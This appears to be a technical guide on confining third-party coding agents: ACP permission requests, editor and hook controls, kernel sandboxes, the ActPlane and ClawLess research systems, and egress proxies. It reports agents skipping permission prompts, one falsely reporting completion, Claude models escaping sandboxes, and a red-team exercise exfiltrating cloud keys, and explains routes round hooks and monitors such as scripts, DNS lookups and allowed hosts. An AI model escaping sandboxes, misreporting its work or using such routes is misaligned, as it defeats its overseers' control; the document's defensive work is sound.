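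ACP lets a host answer permission requests automatically, so an agent could ask every time without a person seeing a prompt. This weakens the objection about automation. The rule would still add a round of messages per action, and vendors would lose some freedom to design their own permission systems.

A stronger rule would also have limited effect. In version 1, the host itself carries out the two methods in the proposal, so it can already refuse a write when the call arrives. The agent's own writes and commands are far more common, and a MUST in a specification could not stop a program from performing them without requesting permission. The rule would, however, make a missing request a clear defect, which would help with faulty agents. The compromise has the same limit, because the agent program would write the record of the decision.

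### Copilot CLI and Cursor

Widely used agents have failed to request permission. In *ACP mode should send session/request_permission for tool calls instead of auto-approving*, Copilot CLI user jflam reports a small experiment with four agents. A test program acting as the host asked each agent to create a text file, then approved and counted every permission request. Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex asked before writing the file, but Copilot CLI 0.0.372 wrote it without sending a request.

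jflam calls this a violation of ACP, which overstates the agent's duty under a MAY. The practical complaint is sound, though. An editor that connected to that version could not show a prompt, apply a company's rules or keep a log of approvals, and nothing in the exchange told it that requests were missing. The experiment covered one kind of write per agent, so the three agents that passed may still skip requests for other operations.

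Copilot CLI later began sending permission requests. In *copilot --acp responses return incorrect tool IDs when requesting permissions*, richardpark-msft reports that by version 0.0.382 it sent them for shell commands, but with the wrong identifier. The requests carried a general label such as "shell-permission" instead of the tool call's unique code, which other messages used. A host that relied on the identifier could not match the request to the command on the screen. GitHub still describes ACP support as a public preview, and its current sample client includes code to handle permission requests.

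Cursor's agent changed in a similar way. In the forum thread *ACP*, a version from February 2026 sent no permission request and falsely reported completion. The thread closed automatically with no fix announced. A later report on the same forum, also headed *ACP*, shows that a version from July 2026 does send requests. In that user's logs, the agent asked before running `pwd`, `cat package.json` and `date`.

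Both agents now ask for permission in at least some cases where they previously did not, but a later update could remove these requests. A deployer can repeat jflam's test after each update by giving the agent a harmless task that requires a write, refusing the request, and checking whether the file exists. Checking for the file is necessary because the agent's own status report may be wrong, as it was in Cursor's February version.

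### What version 2 removes

Version 1 of ACP let hosts carry out some actions themselves. When an agent used the host's method for writing a file, the host's code wrote the file, so it could refuse a path outside the project and compare the new text with the old. When an agent used the host's terminal methods, the host started the command, so it could choose the environment, run the command in a sandbox, read the actual output and end the process. The host could therefore enforce a refusal of these operations even against a hostile program, provided the program had no other way to perform the action.

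The first draft of version 2, which Agent Client Protocol (2026) announced on 20 July, drops these little-used methods. In the proposal to remove them, benbrandt also says that many agents were moving towards their own sandboxes and settings for running commands, and that the project will look at ways to configure those sandboxes. Version 2 replaces the host's terminal with one that only displays output. The agent runs the command and sends the host a copy of the output. The host can't type into this terminal, and it can request an interruption only if the agent supports that feature.

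The loss is small for most deployments, because an agent that could use the host's methods could also bypass them. The methods mattered more when combined with a sandbox. If a sandbox blocks all direct access to files and other programs, leaving the host's methods as the only means of access, every write and command passes through the host's code. That arrangement would meet Anderson's requirement of checking every access, and version 1 offered a common interface for it.

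A host can still build the same thing by offering file and command tools through its own MCP server. The agent then has to use those tools instead of its built-in ones. Version 2 does not define these tools, so each host may design them differently. A draft Agent Client Protocol proposal would have proxies between host and agent supply standard versions, which would restore a common interface if hosts adopted it.

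Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol is not yet final. It moved from draft to preview in November 2026, and the protocol's guide describes the preview as ready to build on but "not frozen". The guide also calls the core of the new version "stable v2" to distinguish it from experimental features, which can give the impression that the whole version is finished. The list of breaking changes was still growing at the end of October.

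The host can keep the old methods by requesting version 1 from agents that support it, but it has to do this when it connects. If a host requests version 2 from an agent that knows only version 1, the agent can fall back to version 1, but it won't recognise the host's offer of file and terminal methods, because version 2 has no place for it. The host then has to reconnect and request version 1. A host that upgrades without noticing this could lose its control over file writes even with agents that have not changed.

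Version 2 keeps permission requests and makes them clearer. In version 1, agents often put the prompt text into the tool call's title, which changed the description shown elsewhere in the editor. In a proposal on permission requests, benbrandt separates the prompt from the title and adds a command format that states the exact command and its working directory, which a host's automatic rules can match.

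However, the structured part of a permission request is still optional, so a request may contain only a title and a choice of answers. The safe response is then to ask the user or refuse, because a rule could match only the agent's own wording. Requesting permission is also still optional for the agent (a MAY), and enforcement happens inside the agent program.

### Zed's rules and external agents

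Zed's own agent shows what a host can do when the tools are part of its own code. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes rules that match text patterns against the terminal command, file path or web address a tool is about to use. A rule can allow the action, deny it or require confirmation. If several rules match, denial takes priority over confirmation, and confirmation over permission. If no rule matches, Zed asks for confirmation unless the user has changed that default.

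Zed also splits a chain of commands into its parts and checks each one, so it catches a forbidden command chained to a permitted one. A few built-in rules, which no setting can override, block commands that recursively delete the root, home, current, or parent folder. These rules apply only to the terminal tool. They match the text of a command, not its effect, so a script that deletes the same folder would not trigger them.

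For an external agent, much of this configuration does not apply. Zed sets out the boundary as follows.

| Setting | In a thread with an external agent |
|---|---|
| Model and provider | Usually belongs to the agent |
| Login, API keys and subscriptions | Usually belong to the agent |
| Profiles for Zed's own agent | Do not apply unless the integration says so |
| Zed's skills (stored instructions for particular tasks) | Do not apply as Zed skills |
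| The agent's own skills and instructions | Depend on the agent |
| MCP servers set up in Zed | Zed may forward them to the agent |
| MCP servers set up in the agent | The agent may also read these |
| Tool permissions | Zed's may cover ACP and forwarded tools; the agent's built-in tools follow its own rules |

The last row has the most direct consequence for security. Developers often keep passwords in `.env` files, so suppose a user has a rule in Zed that denies edits to any file whose path contains `.env`. Zed's code checks the path and blocks the edit if Zed's own agent tries to make it with its editing tool, but an edit made with Claude Code's built-in tool doesn't pass through Zed's code. To block that edit, the user would need an equivalent rule in Claude Code or a sandbox that makes the file unavailable.

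The two rows about MCP servers can also mislead. Deleting a server from Zed's settings removes it for Zed's own agent, but an external agent can still connect if its own configuration lists the server. To withdraw a tool from every agent, a deployer has to revoke access at the server.

### Managed settings, hooks and system prompts

Deployers can instead place rules inside the agent program. Managed settings are rules that an administrator distributes to every copy of an agent and that ordinary users are not supposed to change. Deployers can also attach hooks to the agent's tool calls, and a host can add to the system prompt. All three are cooperative controls because they work only if the agent program reads the settings, calls the hooks or passes on the instructions.

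Hooks can cover actions that permission requests miss. An agent usually doesn't request permission for an action that its settings have already approved. Agent Client Protocol notes that automatically approved edits skip the permission check. For developers who want to record file changes, it suggests a hook that runs before the tool, such as Claude Code's. A deployer who wants to check every edit can use the same hook.

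A host can also use hooks to apply its policy to an agent's built-in tools. OpenClaw has a separate integration for OpenAI's Codex that doesn't use ACP. According to OpenClaw, this integration installs a hook for each turn that lets OpenClaw's plugins block a Codex tool call before it runs, and it sends Codex's permission requests through OpenClaw's approval system. OpenClaw can therefore help decide which shell commands run inside Codex. It has more control over the tools it supplies, because its own code executes them.

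How someone starts the agent may determine whether such a control works. When OpenClaw runs Codex through ACP, it gives Codex a separate configuration folder and copies only selected settings into it, including the sandbox mode but not the hooks. In those sessions, a user can't count on a hook in the normal Codex configuration to block dangerous commands.

The July report on Cursor describes a similar gap. The user had chosen a mode in which a classifier approves safe commands, and had listed safe commands in a project file called `permissions.json`. Through ACP, the agent ignored both and asked about every command. To check which settings files the agent read, the user put an invalid entry in each. The one in `permissions.json` had no effect, while the one in `cli.json` stopped the agent from starting. Here the agent erred on the side of safety by asking too often, but an agent that ignored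 a list of forbidden commands could run them with just as little warning to the user. The test also shows only that the program reads a file, so a deployer still has to try a forbidden action and see whether the agent refuses it.

For a system prompt to work, the agent program must pass it on, and the model must follow it even when a document it reads contains conflicting instructions. ACP added a standard way for hosts to supply system prompts in November 2026, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Updates*. An agent that advertises this feature lets the host append instructions to its own, and some agents also let the host replace their default instructions. Agent Client Protocol lists the adapters for Claude and Codex as early implementations. Replacing the defaults needs caution because they may include the publisher's safety rules. A system prompt is suitable for telling the agent how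 a project works or which tasks to avoid, but unsuitable for rules that must always be followed.

Settings and hooks are more dependable than that when the agent program is honest and works correctly, because injected text can't override them. They can also use information that the kernel lacks, such as which tool the model chose and with what arguments. Like a host's own policy file, they must be stored where the agent can't change them.

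Some rules are worth enforcing in two places. For example, a company might forbid its agents to push code to the main branch. A hook that blocks `git push` stops the attempt early and can give the model the reason, so that the model proposes a change for review instead of trying other commands. But the agent could bypass the hook by pushing from inside a script, or an update might break the hook. If the repository service also rejects direct pushes to that branch from the agent's account, the main branch stays unchanged in both cases.

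## Operating system sandboxes around the agent

Zed and OpenClaw have sandboxes for their own agents, but these don't cover external agents. To confine an external agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, a deployer has to start the whole program inside a sandbox. The kernel then applies the same limits to the agent, the commands it runs and anything those commands start, whether or not the agent requests permission.

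### Starting an agent inside a sandbox

Suppose Ana, a developer, wants an external agent to work on a web shop whose code is in `/home/ana/shop`. The agent should be able to write to that folder, read the system's libraries and programs, and reach two network hosts, the model provider's and a software package registry's. On Linux, the editor can set this up with Bubblewrap, a small program that builds a sandbox and starts another program inside it.

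Bubblewrap first has the kernel create new namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own view of one part of the system. A new mount namespace gives the agent its own folder tree, which starts out empty. A new process namespace hides the editor and Ana's other programs from the agent, and a new network namespace leaves it with no connection to other machines.

The host then gives the agent access to selected folders by attaching them to the empty tree. It attaches `/usr`, which holds most system libraries, as read-only, and the project folder as writable. The agent also needs its own program files, a temporary folder, and somewhere to keep its login and conversation history, so the host supplies a home folder that contains nothing else. Ana's private keys are not in this tree, so if the agent tries to open them, the kernel returns an error saying that the file does not exist.

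Next, the host removes privileges the agent would otherwise inherit. It passes on only the environment variables the agent needs. It also closes any files the editor has open, since a child process can keep using an open file even if the sandbox wouldn't let it open that file again. Bubblewrap sets a kernel flag, `no_new_privs`, that stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining more rights than the user who starts them. The host can also filter system calls at this point.

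Bubblewrap starts the agent only after these limits are in place. An agent that ran even briefly without them could open a file or start a helper program that stayed outside the sandbox.

Any program the agent starts inherits the agent's namespaces, filters and flag, and can't remove them, so a test script that the agent writes and runs has no more access than the agent. A program that a service outside the sandbox starts at the agent's request doesn't inherit these restrictions. For this reason, according to Zed's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands in Zed can't open Unix-domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

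Enforcing Ana's limit of two network hosts also requires a proxy. Her rule identifies the hosts by name, but the kernel handles connections by numeric address, and those addresses may change. The sandbox therefore allows network connections only to the proxy, which checks the host names.

| What the agent attempts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the shop project | Works | The folder is writable |
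| Load a system library | Works | The folder is readable |
| Change a system library | Fails | The folder is read-only |
| Read Ana's private keys or another project | Fails | The files are absent from the agent's folder tree |
| Stop the editor or inspect its memory | Fails | The agent can't see the process |
| Gain administrator rights through `sudo` | Fails | The `no_new_privs` flag is set |
| Download a package from the registry | Works | The proxy allows the host |
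| Connect to any other host | Fails | The proxy refuses, and no other route exists |

The agent can still do harm with the access it has. It can delete the project, including Ana's uncommitted work. It can also delete the project's history unless the host makes the Git folder read-only. It can read any passwords in the project folder and send them to the model provider's host along with the source code, because the agent can't work without sending file contents there. It may also be able to send data out through the package registry. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an optional list of recommended addresses for GitLab's own agents, including package registries, code hosts and cloud storage, and warns that data could leave through them.

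The agent can also write code with hidden flaws, or report that the tests passed when it never ran them. Trusted software outside the sandbox may later act on files the agent wrote inside it. Ana can reduce these risks by giving the agent a copy of the project that contains no passwords, keeping a backup elsewhere, and reviewing the changes before she uses them.

### Which kernel each mechanism relies on

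Landlock, an alternative to Bubblewrap, is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. A launcher gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations to allow in each, has it apply the list, and then starts the agent. The agent and its child processes can add restrictions later but can't lift any. Landlock leaves the folder tree as it is and refuses access to everything that isn't on the list. Its network rules work on port numbers, so they can't limit the agent to two named hosts.

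A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, controls which kernel functions a program may use. At each system call, the kernel runs a short filter program that decides whether to allow the call based on its number and numeric arguments. A filter can forbid whole kinds of operation, such as inspecting another process, and reduces the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can try to exploit. However, it can't allow access to one folder and refuse another, because the program passes a file's path as a pointer to text in its own memory, and the filter can't follow the pointer.

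The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. A launcher supplies a profile with rules for files, network connections and system services, and the kernel applies it to the program and its children. Zed's profile for its own agent's commands allows only the system services that developer tools need. It leaves out services that could start processes outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record sound.

Containers, such as Docker's, combine namespaces with limits on memory and processor time, and usually a system-call filter. Each container has its own copy of the libraries and programs it needs but shares the machine's kernel with everything else.

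| Mechanism | What it restricts | Which kernel the deployer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Files and folders, and network ports | The machine's Linux kernel |
| Namespaces with Bubblewrap | Which files, processes and network connections exist for the program | The machine's Linux kernel |
| System-call filter (seccomp) | Which kernel functions the program may call | The machine's Linux kernel |
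| Seatbelt | Files, network connections and system services | The macOS kernel |
| Container | Files, processes, network connections, memory and processor time | The machine's Linux kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Most direct contact with the machine's kernel | The user-space kernel, and the machine's kernel for the calls it still makes |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside the virtual hardware and any shared folders | A separate guest kernel inside, and the hypervisor at the boundary |

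A flaw in a shared kernel can defeat all of the first five, because sandboxed code calls that kernel directly. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) therefore recommends full virtualization. A virtual machine has its own guest kernel, which handles the agent's system calls. A program that takes over the guest kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach anything else.

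gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It runs as an ordinary program and answers most of the agent's system calls itself, so the agent has much less contact with the real kernel. NVIDIA prefers this to a fully shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of a virtual machine. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, rate the security of both as high. They give gVisor the advantage because a virtual machine makes it harder for the agent to work with files and programs on the host, and because deploying one takes privileges that they consider unavailable in cloud environments. The point about privileges hardly matters on a developer's own laptop.

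In support of gVisor, Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five with severity scores above 9 out of 10, and only one for user-space kernels. These counts also depend on how many people use a product and search it for flaws. Zed's experience with Ubuntu shows that sandbox features can add risk. Attackers have exploited the kernel feature that lets ordinary users create namespaces, so Ubuntu restricted it from version 23.10. Ubuntu has included a security profile that lets Bubblewrap create namespaces since version 25.04, but users of earlier versions with the restriction may have to install the profile themselves.

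How strong the sandbox must be depends partly on the agent's model. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. A deployer may therefore need strong isolation even when the agent's publisher is honest.

### Wrapping the whole agent or only its tools

The Zed editor applies its sandbox to individual tools. It runs its own agent's terminal commands in a sandbox and restricts which hosts the agent's fetch tool can contact. The agent's other tools, including those for editing files, run outside the sandbox under Zed's permission rules. The sandbox also does not cover extensions, the user's own terminal tabs or language servers, which analyse code as the user types.

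By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the file system and write to the project and a temporary folder, but it has no network access. The command can't send a private key anywhere by itself, but if it prints the key, the agent receives the text and sends it to the model provider. Blocking a tool's network access therefore doesn't guarantee that the data it reads stays on the machine.

Zed can cut a command off from the network because the editor makes the model calls outside the sandbox. A sandbox around an entire external agent has to allow those calls, unless the model runs locally, and has to contain the agent's login. Per-tool wrapping can therefore restrict a single command more tightly, but it requires trusting whoever wrote the code that puts each command in its sandbox. That code is part of the editor for Zed's own agent and part of Anthropic's program for Claude Code.

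Agent programs can sandbox their own commands, and the kernel enforces the sandbox once it exists. But the agent program decides whether to create the sandbox and what to allow in it, so the sandbox is a cooperative control, unlike one that the host creates before the agent starts.

The outer sandbox and the agent's own sandbox can conflict if a deployer uses both. An agent program needs to create namespaces to sandbox its commands with Bubblewrap, and the outer sandbox may forbid that. The agent may then refuse to run commands or run them without the inner sandbox. If it runs them, the outer limits still apply, but a misled model could use the agent's login or other files that the inner sandbox would have hidden.

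NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, if possible under a separate user account, because many products sandbox only shell commands and leave out hooks, local tool servers and sometimes file editing. Sandboxing the whole editor protects the rest of the machine from both the editor and the agent, but it doesn't protect the editor from the agent. For a third-party agent, the host needs a boundary around the agent itself, even if there is another around the editor.

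If the agent starts a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a child process, the server inherits the agent's sandbox. A server that queries a company database then can't reach the database unless the agent can too, and opening the sandbox to the database would give the agent the same network route. The deployer can instead run the server outside the sandbox and let the agent connect to it, so that the server accepts only the queries its own rules allow.

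### Exceptions to the sandbox

A sandbox that blocks too much gives users a reason to turn it off. When a command in Zed needs more access, the agent can request a specific network host or folder, or permission to run without the sandbox, and it must give a reason. The user can approve the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed advises granting the narrowest access that works, since the kernel enforces only the limits that remain. An agent with write access to the whole home folder, for example, can change anything the user keeps there.

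Zed's sandbox always blocks writes to Git's internal files, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. An agent that needs to commit from the terminal must therefore run that command without the sandbox. GitLab's sandbox for its own agents permits access to Git configuration.

NVIDIA is stricter than Zed about approvals and argues against ever storing them, because an approval given for a legitimate change could also cover a later attack. But frequent prompts get users into the habit of approving without reading, so NVIDIA aims to make prompts rare. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may perform a short list of other approved operations. A company-wide list blocks access to the most sensitive files, and users cannot override it. Only the remaining actions need the user's approval.

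The full set of controls is as follows.

| Control | NVIDIA's classification | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known destinations | Required | Prevents data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | Prevents lasting changes to the user's environment and several kinds of escape |
| Block all writes to agent configuration files | Required | Protects settings that control extensions and permissions |
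| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and information about the machine |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers functions that tool-level sandboxes leave out |
| Use a virtual machine | Recommended | Keeps a kernel flaw from exposing the whole machine |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Stops an old approval from covering a new attack |
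| Inject only the secrets the task needs | Recommended | Limits what an attacker can use |
| Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Removes old code, data and credentials |

NVIDIA chose its required controls to guard against prompt injection rather than a malicious agent program. For a third-party program of uncertain origin, blocking reads outside the workspace should also be required, because the program has at least one permitted connection and could send out anything it can read. So should injecting only the necessary secrets, because the program has every credential in its environment from the moment it starts.

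NVIDIA leaves out the risk of wrong or manipulated agent output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. None of the nine controls would detect a flaw that the agent deliberately wrote into the project.

### Why system calls don't reveal purpose

As Errico points out, a kernel monitor observes system calls but not their purpose. When an agent sends encrypted data to a code repository service, the kernel receives an address, a handle for the connection and a block of bytes. These may look the same whether the data is the bug fix the user requested or a customer list.

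Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, estimated how many of the rules people write for agents can be enforced at the operating-system level. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. Of these, 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style, such as a request to explain changes, and 38% required inspecting a file's contents. Another 29% concerned a single operation, such as deleting a file. The remaining 16% depended on the order of operations or the movement of data, as in "run tests before committing". The kernel can observe the events relevant to the last two groups, which make up about 45% of the rules.

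Even these rules are often too vague to enforce as written. "Run the tests", for example, means different commands in different projects. Only 26% of the rules that concerned files, commands or connections included everything an enforcement mechanism would need. For the others, someone has to supply the missing details from knowledge of the project or the task.

### ActPlane's rules in the kernel

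In ActPlane, an open-source system, the agent supplies this knowledge as rules that the kernel enforces. The agent reads the project's instructions and writes the rules in a small language. One rule stops a Git commit unless the tests have passed since the source code last changed. A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, which an eBPF program checks at each relevant event. eBPF is a Linux feature for running small, restricted programs in the kernel.

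ActPlane enforces rules about earlier events by attaching labels to processes, files and network destinations. If a process reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label. The label passes to its child processes and to any file it writes, and then to any process that reads that file. A rule can then block any process with the label from opening a network connection. This is Schneider's monitor for "no send after a file read", extended to many files and processes. The rule would also stop an agent that copied the passwords into its notes from sending the notes later in the same session.

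A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" only sends a message to the agent. If a privileged process loads rules before the agent starts, the agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those rules. Rules that the agent writes for itself help a well-meaning agent follow instructions, but they don't protect against a hostile one, because it could choose not to write them.

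Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules, with five recorded runs for each. For each rule, two runs came close to breaking it but complied. In the other three, the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. After each intervention, a language model continued the task for up to five steps, and another judged whether the outcome complied with the rule.

| Enforcement | Correct outcomes in 190 runs | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly stopped, out of 76 |
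|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that checks each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tools | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations to the agent | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's lead came mainly from violations carried out through scripts and harmless-looking files. Checks on tool calls largely miss these because the forbidden operation happens after the tool has started. A benchmark with fewer of these indirect violations would show a smaller lead.

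For a deployer who distrusts the agent program, ActPlane's detection rate is more useful than its rate of correct outcomes, which also depends on the agent acting on explanations of refusals that a malicious program would ignore. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Rules that were too narrow caused misses, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful stops. Detection rose to 94.7% after the rule-writing model saw the evidence from each missed run and revised its rules once. This shows that the rules are easy to correct, but not how the revised rules would perform on new violations, because the repeat test used the same runs.

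When a model translated all 607 rules that the kernel could enforce, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent of a violation without blocking it. A deployer would have to change the important ones to "block" before relying on them against an untrusted program.

A separate test is closer to that situation, because ActPlane loaded the rules before the agent started. Zheng and colleagues used 361 workplace tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A model wrote rules from each task description without access to the benchmark's scoring method. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It missed harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside other services. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without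 it. Real users seldom state the harmful step in their request, so a rule writer would usually have less information than in this test.

The added running time was small. With 32 rules loaded, a recorded sequence of agent actions took 1.9% longer and a Linux kernel build took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. None of these runs triggered a rule.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the command `git` doesn't cover a different program that does the same thing. Rules about files and destinations are more robust for this reason. Zheng and colleagues also leave the compiler out of the trusted computing base, arguing that its faults could weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too narrow, because the deployer's rules also go through the compiler before they reach the kernel, so a faulty translation could weaken them too.

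### ClawLess's formal policies

ClawLess starts from the assumption that every agent will eventually become malicious. Lu and colleagues describe the system as a set of entities, such as files, processes and network connections, and assign permissions on each entity to three scopes. The monitor has the most permissions, the agent has fewer, and scripts that the agent downloads have the fewest. For every entity e, the permissions P must satisfy:

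P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

In words, a downloaded script can never have a permission that the agent lacks, and the agent can never have one that the monitor lacks. The "Visible" permission lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. Permissions can also change over time. For example, once the agent has read a sensitive file, a rule can remove its permission to write to outgoing connections. Like the rule about customer files, this one needs an exception for the model provider.

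ClawLess uses an automatic solver to check whether a proposed configuration contradicts the deployer's policies. For instance, if a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script directly, the solver reports a conflict with the policy that such scripts must run in their own sandbox. A compiler then translates each permission into rules for system calls. This takes care because Linux often has several calls for nearly the same operation, and one call may need more than one permission. For example, `sendfile`, which copies data straight from a file to a connection, requires permission to read the file and to write to the connection. ClawLess runs the agent on gVisor and uses small kernel programs to check the agent's system calls.

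Lu and colleagues describe the resulting policies as formally verified. The solver verifies that the configuration is consistent with the policies, but not that the compiler, gVisor and the kernel programs carry them out correctly. Lu and colleagues assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they acknowledge that no software or hardware is free of them.

The paper reports no tests of ClawLess, so its accuracy and overhead are unknown. It also does not explain how a failed check stops a system call. ClawLess places its checks at tracepoints, which ActPlane uses only to observe events and to end a process afterwards. ActPlane needs a different kernel mechanism to refuse an operation before it happens. ClawLess offers a clear way to write policies for an untrusted agent, but there is more evidence for ActPlane.

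### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox may be unavailable because a required program is missing or the machine forbids new namespaces. The host must then either refuse to run the agent (fail closed) or run it without protection (fail open).

By default, GitLab runs an agent without a sandbox if it can't create one. GitLab calls an automated agent job a flow and runs it on a machine called a runner. When the job starts, the runner looks for Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a launcher that uses Bubblewrap on Linux. It writes the sandbox settings to a file and tests whether the launcher can create a sandbox. If the test succeeds, the whole flow runs inside the sandbox. The flow can then write to its working folder and to `/tmp`, can't read the user's private keys for remote servers, and can reach only GitLab's own services and addresses that the administrator or project has approved.

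GitLab cautions that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected". If the test fails, the flow runs anyway and a warning appears in the job log. The network rules still appear in the settings but have no effect, so the job can connect to anything its runner can reach.

Since version 19.6, an administrator can require the sandbox for a group of projects or an entire installation. Projects can't turn the requirement off, and a job fails if its sandbox can't start. But the runner checks only for a command called `srt` inside the job. A project that uses its own system image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation for those projects. GitLab also notes that the setup script runs before the sandbox starts and can read the flow's access tokens, so it advises requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the file that contains the script.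 It also suggests a firewall on the runner, which limits the job's connections even if the sandbox never starts.

The settings file needs the same protection as any other policy file, and GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes how the developers protected it. Models often use `/tmp` for scratch files, but the original sandbox blocked most of that folder, so the agents used awkward workarounds. The developers opened `/tmp` and moved the settings to a separate folder that the agent can't write to. In the sandbox launcher, rules that deny writing override rules that allow it, so the agent still couldn't change the settings if a later rule gave it broader write access.

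Failing open keeps people working when the sandbox is unavailable, which is presumably why GitLab made it the default, but it doesn't prevent every interruption. In June 2026, new projects with the default configuration could not start flows while sandboxing was active. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), the cause was a change to that configuration that was incompatible with the sandbox's network proxy. Failing open didn't help, apparently because the sandbox itself had started.

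Zed may also run commands without a sandbox. On Linux, it may do this if Bubblewrap is missing or can't create a sandbox. It then puts a warning in the command's output, which the user may not see until the command has run. On Windows, the terminal sandbox works only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), and without WSL Zed uses the normal shell. For an untrusted external agent, the host should test the sandbox before launch and refuse to start the agent if the test fails.

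Zed rejects older copies of Bubblewrap that start with administrator rights, the one case in which it refuses a sandbox program that would run. It does so because text from the model influences some of the arguments it passes to Bubblewrap, and a program with administrator rights should not act on those arguments.

### Testing the rules

A settings file doesn't show which rules are in force. In GitLab, for example, an administrator can choose whether projects may add to the list of permitted network addresses. If they may not, GitLab ignores a project's additions to that list but still applies its additions to the forbidden list. GitLab also reads a project's configuration only from its default branch, so a change has no effect until someone merges it. To check the rules, GitLab recommends running a flow that prints evidence of what the sandbox allows.

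The same method works for an external agent, but the agent's own report may be false, so the deployer should run their own short script in the agent's place, with the same sandbox settings. The script tries to write inside and outside the project, read a dummy key file in the real home folder, and connect to an approved host and an unapproved one.

Some of these attempts should succeed. If they all fail, the script may be broken, so the failures would not show that the sandbox works. The deployer should also check the results from outside the sandbox, by looking for the written files and reading the proxy's log. An update to the kernel, the launcher or the system image can change the outcome, so the deployer should rerun this test with each update, along with the test of permission requests.

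## Network gateways, tool brokers and credentials

A sandbox around an agent program usually leaves one route to other machines, through a proxy that the host controls. This proxy, also called an egress gateway, can refuse a request, attach a key that the agent doesn't have, and keep a log. It is an external control because it treats every program in the sandbox the same way, whether or not the program is trustworthy.

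### One request through the proxy

Suppose Ana's agent has repaired the web shop's checkout page and is about to open a pull request on GitHub so her colleagues can review the change. GitHub requires an access token, which the host keeps outside the sandbox.

1. The agent connects to the proxy and asks for `api.github.com`.
2. The proxy looks for that name on its list of permitted hosts. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses the connection and logs the attempt.
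3. The proxy decrypts the request. It can do this because the host has installed the proxy's certificate in the sandbox, so the agent program accepts the proxy in GitHub's place.
4. The proxy removes any credential the agent supplied and attaches the real token.
5. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection and returns the reply to the agent.
6. The proxy logs the time, the agent, the address and the result.

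This can take only a few lines of code. In an example from Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), a short JavaScript function runs whenever code in the sandbox contacts `github.com`. It copies the request's headers, adds the secret and sends the request on. The same function could also log, change or cancel the request.

Some programs accept only the service's own certificate. For these, the proxy can still check the host name, but it can't read the request or attach anything to it, so the agent has to hold a real token.

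### Closing the other routes

Many programs find their proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. If the host sets the variable but leaves other connections open, the proxy is only a cooperative control, since a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. A direct connection leaves no entry in the proxy's log, so a clean log does not show that the agent sent nothing. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes a scale that rates the strength of sandbox controls from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. Proxy variables get a 1, while limits that the kernel enforces irreversibly get a 3.

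The sandbox therefore has to block every connection except the one to the proxy. That includes name lookups, because an agent that can query outside name servers can encode data in the names it asks for. The proxy can do the lookups instead. A deployer who tests the block should remove the proxy variables first, because a test script that obeys them uses the proxy even if a direct route exists.

*Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), written for the gateway vendor Zuplo, recounts an exercise at Anthropic in which testers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt told the model to read the employee's Amazon cloud keys and send them to an outside address, and the model did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat them as suspicious. A list of allowed destinations would have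 blocked the transfers. If the keys had been kept outside the sandbox, the agent would have had no keys to send.

### What a destination list cannot decide

An allowlist entry for GitHub permits more than Ana's pull request. A misled agent could use the same address, and perhaps the same token, to publish her source code in a public repository. A proxy that reads requests can limit this by allowing new pull requests only in the web shop's own repository, but it can't reliably detect a customer's details hidden in the text of a pull request.

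Requests that only fetch a page can also carry data, because the agent composes the web address. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discusses this in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He considers traffic inspection useful for visibility but wouldn't rely on it to catch injected instructions, since an attacker needs only one variant that the filter misses. Public package registries are another weak point, and he recommends replacing them with an internal repository so the company can hold back new releases and unreviewed packages.

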